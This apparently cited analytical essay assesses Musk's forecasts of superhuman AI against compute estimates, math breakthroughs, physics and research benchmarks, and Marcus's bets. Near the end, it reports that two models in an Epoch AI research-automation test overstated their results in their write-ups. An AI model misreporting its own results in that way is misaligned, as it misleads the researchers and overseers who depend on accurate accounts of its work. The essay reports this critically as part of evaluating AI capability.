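Musk's guess of April 2029 was more reasonable than his growth rate. Starting from 2.5 million H100-equivalents in spring 2024, the stock had to grow about fivefold a year to reach 8 billion in five years, and sales had just grown sixfold. If he was wrong, it was because he assumed that the boom of 2023 would continue. To reach 8 billion by April 2029, the stock would now have to grow about sevenfold a year. At the current rate, it will be about 5% of the required size by then, unless matching a brain takes much less computing power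 than Carlsmith thought. In February 2026, Musk said that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in five or six years, which is close to the middle row of the table.

Electricity could push the date back further. Eight billion H100s at 700 watts each, plus as much again for cooling and other equipment, would draw about 11 terawatts, more than 20 times average US electricity use. Google's TPU v7, a much newer chip, uses about 40% less power for the same number of operations. Chips would have to become far more efficient than that, or the world would need many new power plants.

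Equal computing power still wouldn't mean equal intelligence. By Carlsmith's estimate, a single H100, which Nvidia began selling in 2022, matches the computing power of a human brain, yet no model running on one H100 that year could do the work of an ordinary office employee. His estimate assumes the necessary software, which didn't exist in 2022. Many AI chips also aren't used for anything like general thinking. Outside estimates cited by Epoch AI suggest that Meta was using roughly half of its AI chips to choose posts and advertisements in mid-2025.

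The estimate of 8 billion H100s could also be too high. Brains use much of their capacity for moving, seeing and keeping the body alive, and millions of people work out the same things separately. A well-designed AI could skip most of that, so it might outdo humanity at intellectual work with far fewer chips.

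## Was AI smarter than any human by the date he gave, and is it now?

AI wasn't smarter than any human by the end of 2025, or by April 2026, unless Musk only meant that it would beat people at certain hard tasks. It has improved so much since then that the answer for December 2026 depends largely on how one reads the forecast. Musk could have meant that:

- AI would beat the best human at every intellectual task, as Marcus understood him
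- AI would beat any one person across the whole range of intellectual work, even if specialists still beat it in their own fields
- AI would beat the best humans at some of the hardest tasks

Read literally, the last of these came true in 1997, when a chess computer beat the world champion. The claim is more interesting when applied to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, which can attempt almost anything that people can put into words.

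| What Musk may have meant | End of 2025 | April 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beats the best human at every intellectual task | No | No | No |
| Beats any one person across the whole range | No | Probably not | Probably, for work that takes about a day; no, for work that takes weeks |
| Beats the best humans at some of the hardest tasks | Yes, in a programming contest | Yes | Yes, including famous open problems |

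### The end of 2025

The best evidence for Musk's forecast came from contests. In July 2025, several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students. That September, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the ICPC, the top programming contest for university students. The best human team solved 11, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025).

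Contests suit AI, though, because the problems are short and someone already knows the answers. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) points out that the Olympiad results therefore didn't necessarily mean AI would make progress in mathematical research.

AI did much worse at ordinary paid work. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents 240 projects that freelancers had already done for clients, in fields such as architecture, video and game design. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them. No single freelancer has all those skills either, but an able one with time to learn the software would probably complete far more than 2.5% of the projects acceptably.

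AI models also had trouble with long tasks. METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures the length of a software task by how long it takes skilled people, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In November 2025, it estimated nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the best models of that year. For an 80% success rate, the estimate was under half an hour.

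Hendrycks and colleagues tried to measure general ability directly in *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025). They defined AGI as matching a well-educated adult and scored models on ten equally weighted abilities. GPT-5 scored a little under 60% overall and zero on storing long-term memories. A well-educated adult is a much lower standard than the smartest human, so it's hard to see how the first forecast could have come true by the end of 2025 for intellectual work in general.

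### April 2026

Musk's second wording gave him until 8 April 2026. By late March, AI had helped to solve about 50 of the Erdős problems, a long list of questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. It solved some of these largely without human help, according to Dahlgren's *AI for mathematics* (2026). Nobody had solved them before, but they weren't necessarily all hard. Epoch AI, in *FrontierMath*, asked how much the solved ones mattered and how seriously anyone had tried them.

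Meanwhile, AI was failing at puzzles that most people can manage. In March the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. People could solve all of them, but the leading models scored below 1%.

Some academics thought human-level AI had already arrived. Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in Nature in February 2026 (*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*) that general intelligence doesn't require perfection or mastery of every subject, since no person has either. That is a good reply to anyone who treats each chatbot mistake as proof that it isn't intelligent. But their claim was weaker than Musk's, because an AI could be as generally intelligent as people are without being smarter than the smartest of them.

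Politicians and businesspeople have also made the claim, usually with less argument. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported that President Trump ordered federal agencies in late September 2026 to say "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and that Musk welcomed the change. Margaret Mitchell had predicted that declarations like these would come around the end of 2025.

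### The open problems of 2026

A month after Musk's later deadline, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points can lie exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* lists the conjecture among problems that had stumped people for decades. In June, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade AI answers to ten research problems. Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that four AI systems together earned passing grades on seven of the ten.

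In a single release in October, OpenAI published results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given a model. The model had solved 63% of the 372 completely and another 27% in special cases. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the cost of each result very roughly at $100 to $1,000. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and his co-authors consider normal in advanced mathematics. The model failed on about nine problems in ten, but humans hadn't solved those either, so the failures don't count against it in a comparison with humans.

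On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This 167-year-old conjecture limits how far the number of primes below a given point can stray from a standard estimate, and it was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians ran the proof through several proof-checkers the next day.

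Alpöge did much of the thinking. He guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument (MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026)). The proof therefore shows that a mathematician with AI can do what no mathematician had managed alone, but it is weaker evidence about AI by itself. People also can't read the proof yet. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop".

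In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the pseudonymous writer djbinder (2026) tried to measure the whole recent run of solutions to open math problems. Of the 100 open problems that papers mention most often, 32 were solved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. Counterexamples, which are sometimes easier to find than proofs, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. These results go far beyond beating students in a contest, and they settle the easiest version of Musk's forecast.

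### From calculations to open-ended research

Physics gives a better idea of how broad AI's abilities have become. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in different parts of theoretical physics. Each answer was easy to check but hard to guess, and a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 problems right when it could search the web, for an average of under $3 each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 46. Astra at first seemed to have missed several more, but the experts then found mistakes in their own solutions. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could even attempt more than a fraction of the problems.

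However, the physicists had already decided what to calculate. Chandra and colleagues reported the impression that agents proposing their own problems tended to dwell on details a person might find uninteresting. They also wrote that autonomous agents had not yet achieved a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested a less mechanical skill, choosing good experiments, on eight problems in AI research, such as how best to select training data. The model or human expert being tested decided which experiments to run, and a separate AI agent wrote all the code, so programming skill didn't affect the result. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100 chip.

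The best human attempts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time as Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, regardless of how much computing they used, doubled about every 15 months.

Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and a score that a program could calculate. Models did worse in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), an Anthropic test without such a score. It asked them which of two proposals for AI safety research was better and compared their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement between humans.

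In the summer of 2026, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents whole research projects based on the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for model use and additional credits for chips. Researchers who had written the original papers graded the results 2 and 1 on the conference's scale of 1 to 6.

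The agents did all the engineering without trouble, including hundreds of experiments, but their judgment was poor. One planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the work. They also left more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same ways.

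Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. The agents were also at some disadvantage, since the original teams had spent months on their questions. But lack of time doesn't explain the failure of an agent that stops with money and hours left.

Epoch AI got a similar result in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they did not fully solve the task even though they already knew of the method.

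These failures rule out the claim that AI beats the best human at every intellectual task, but not the claim that it beats any one person overall. A researcher who outperforms the agents in one area of machine learning would do worse than them in number theory, fluid dynamics and most other subjects. Averaged over subjects, AI probably now beats anyone alive at problems that take about a day. But people in almost every profession also have to run projects for weeks or months, notice when an approach is failing and try something else. Someone who couldn't do that would seem oddly limited, even if they were brilliant at everything else.

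### Marcus's tasks

Seven of the 14 tasks that Marcus listed in April 2024 were mental ones. Two of these, writing biographies and writing legal briefs, depend mostly on whether AI makes things up, which it still often did in 2025. By the end of that year, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had listed hundreds of court cases in which someone had filed material made up by an AI, usually citations of cases that don't exist. Many of those people had not checked what a chatbot gave them, and a system that looked up every citation would avoid most of these errors.

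ARC-AGI-3 is close to the task of learning a new video game and solving puzzles in it. AI clearly failed that test in March 2026, though the result is too old to be much use in judging December's models. Following a new film is harder to judge, because "know when to laugh" isn't easy to score. Pulitzer-worthy books and Oscar-worthy screenplays are hard to judge too, because even human judges often disagree about them.

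The last task was to make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Leech and his co-authors rate at least three of OpenAI's October results in mathematics as "Fields Medal level", after the most prestigious prize in the subject. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, but that seems a poor reason to give AI no credit for them. "Paradigm-shifting" is a harder condition to meet, since a proof can settle a question without changing how anyone thinks.

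Marcus would have won his bet with Musk easily, because he needed only one task that AI couldn't do. His more recent verdict, on the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, is less convincing. He wrote on 2 September 2026 that "the number AI has solved still looks to be approximately zero" (Marcus, 2026, *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*).

That list kept the seven mental tasks and added three from the bet Marcus offered Musk in 2022, on novels, bug-free code and written proofs. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027. A panel will judge whether each task is technically feasible at a modest cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work.

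The task on proofs looks much closer to solved than to zero progress. After a mathematician objected to the original wording, Marcus and Brundage made the test easier. AI would have to convert all of 20 papers from different areas, using only proofs that build on existing libraries of computer-checked mathematics.

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a statement about whole numbers that Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s. Dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher (Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, November 2026). In October, the company Axiom Math did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. Agents directed by Axiom's staff took 24 days to convert the human proof, about 15,000 pages long, into a form a computer can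 check. They found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*.

Both are far bigger jobs than converting an ordinary paper. They differ somewhat from the test in the bet, since each company chose its own theorem, and a single failure among the 20 papers would count as a loss. Still, systems that can do this could very likely pass. Marcus wrote before Axiom's announcement and at the start of the month in which Anthropic published its proof, so he may simply have been a little early.

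The Riemann proof doesn't settle the programming task, even though it is 17 million lines of code and passed every check. An AI writing a proof can use a proof-checker to find out exactly when it has made a mistake. Someone who describes an app in plain English usually can't give it that feedback, because they haven't worked out every detail of what they want.

A fair count for December 2026 is probably one task and perhaps several more, which is well short of eight.

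### Musk's later dates

Musk has kept making similar forecasts. At Davos in January 2026, he said he thought AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year and "no later than next year" (NDTV's *Will Have AI Smarter Than Any Human By Year End* (2026)). In July he told The Economist that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in around five years, after which it could do everything better than people, "apart from being human perhaps" (the transcript *Elon Musk on AI* (2026)). On 31 August he posted that AI would do anything digital "at a superhuman level by the end of next year".

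| Occasion | Smarter than any human | Change since April 2024 | Smarter than all humans together | Change since April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangen, April 2024 | End of 2025, or by April 2026 | – | About April 2029 | – |
| Davos, January 2026 | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | One to two years later | 2030 or 2031 | Roughly one to two years later |
| The Economist, July 2026 | – | – | About mid-2031 | Just over two years later |
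| X, 31 August 2026 | End of 2027, for anything digital | Two years later | – | – |

Marcus commented that Musk had quietly pushed the date back from 2025 to 2027. He again offered to bet a million dollars, and Musk again didn't respond. The two forecasts are identical if one reads the first as strictly as Marcus does. Otherwise the new one is bolder, because an AI that is superhuman at anything digital must beat every specialist at whatever they do on a computer, including the open-ended research that agents did so badly in the summer.

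Musk estimated in the Tangen interview that AI would exceed all humans together in five years. He spoke to The Economist 27 months later, and his estimate was still five years.

The version of that forecast about ability isn't due until April 2029, so it hasn't failed, but Musk now expects it to come true about two years late. Mathematics is the one field where the forecast already looks plausible. AI and the people using it solved more of the most-discussed problems in six months than mathematicians had in the previous three decades. Nothing similar has happened in fields where a computer can't check the answer.

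Musk's forecast was too early, but most other forecasters have underestimated AI progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and the public did worst. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

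Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the two companies passed that by July. Todd was more bullish than most, but his forecast for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of very hard mathematics problems, was still far too low. He predicted a best score of 32% by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.
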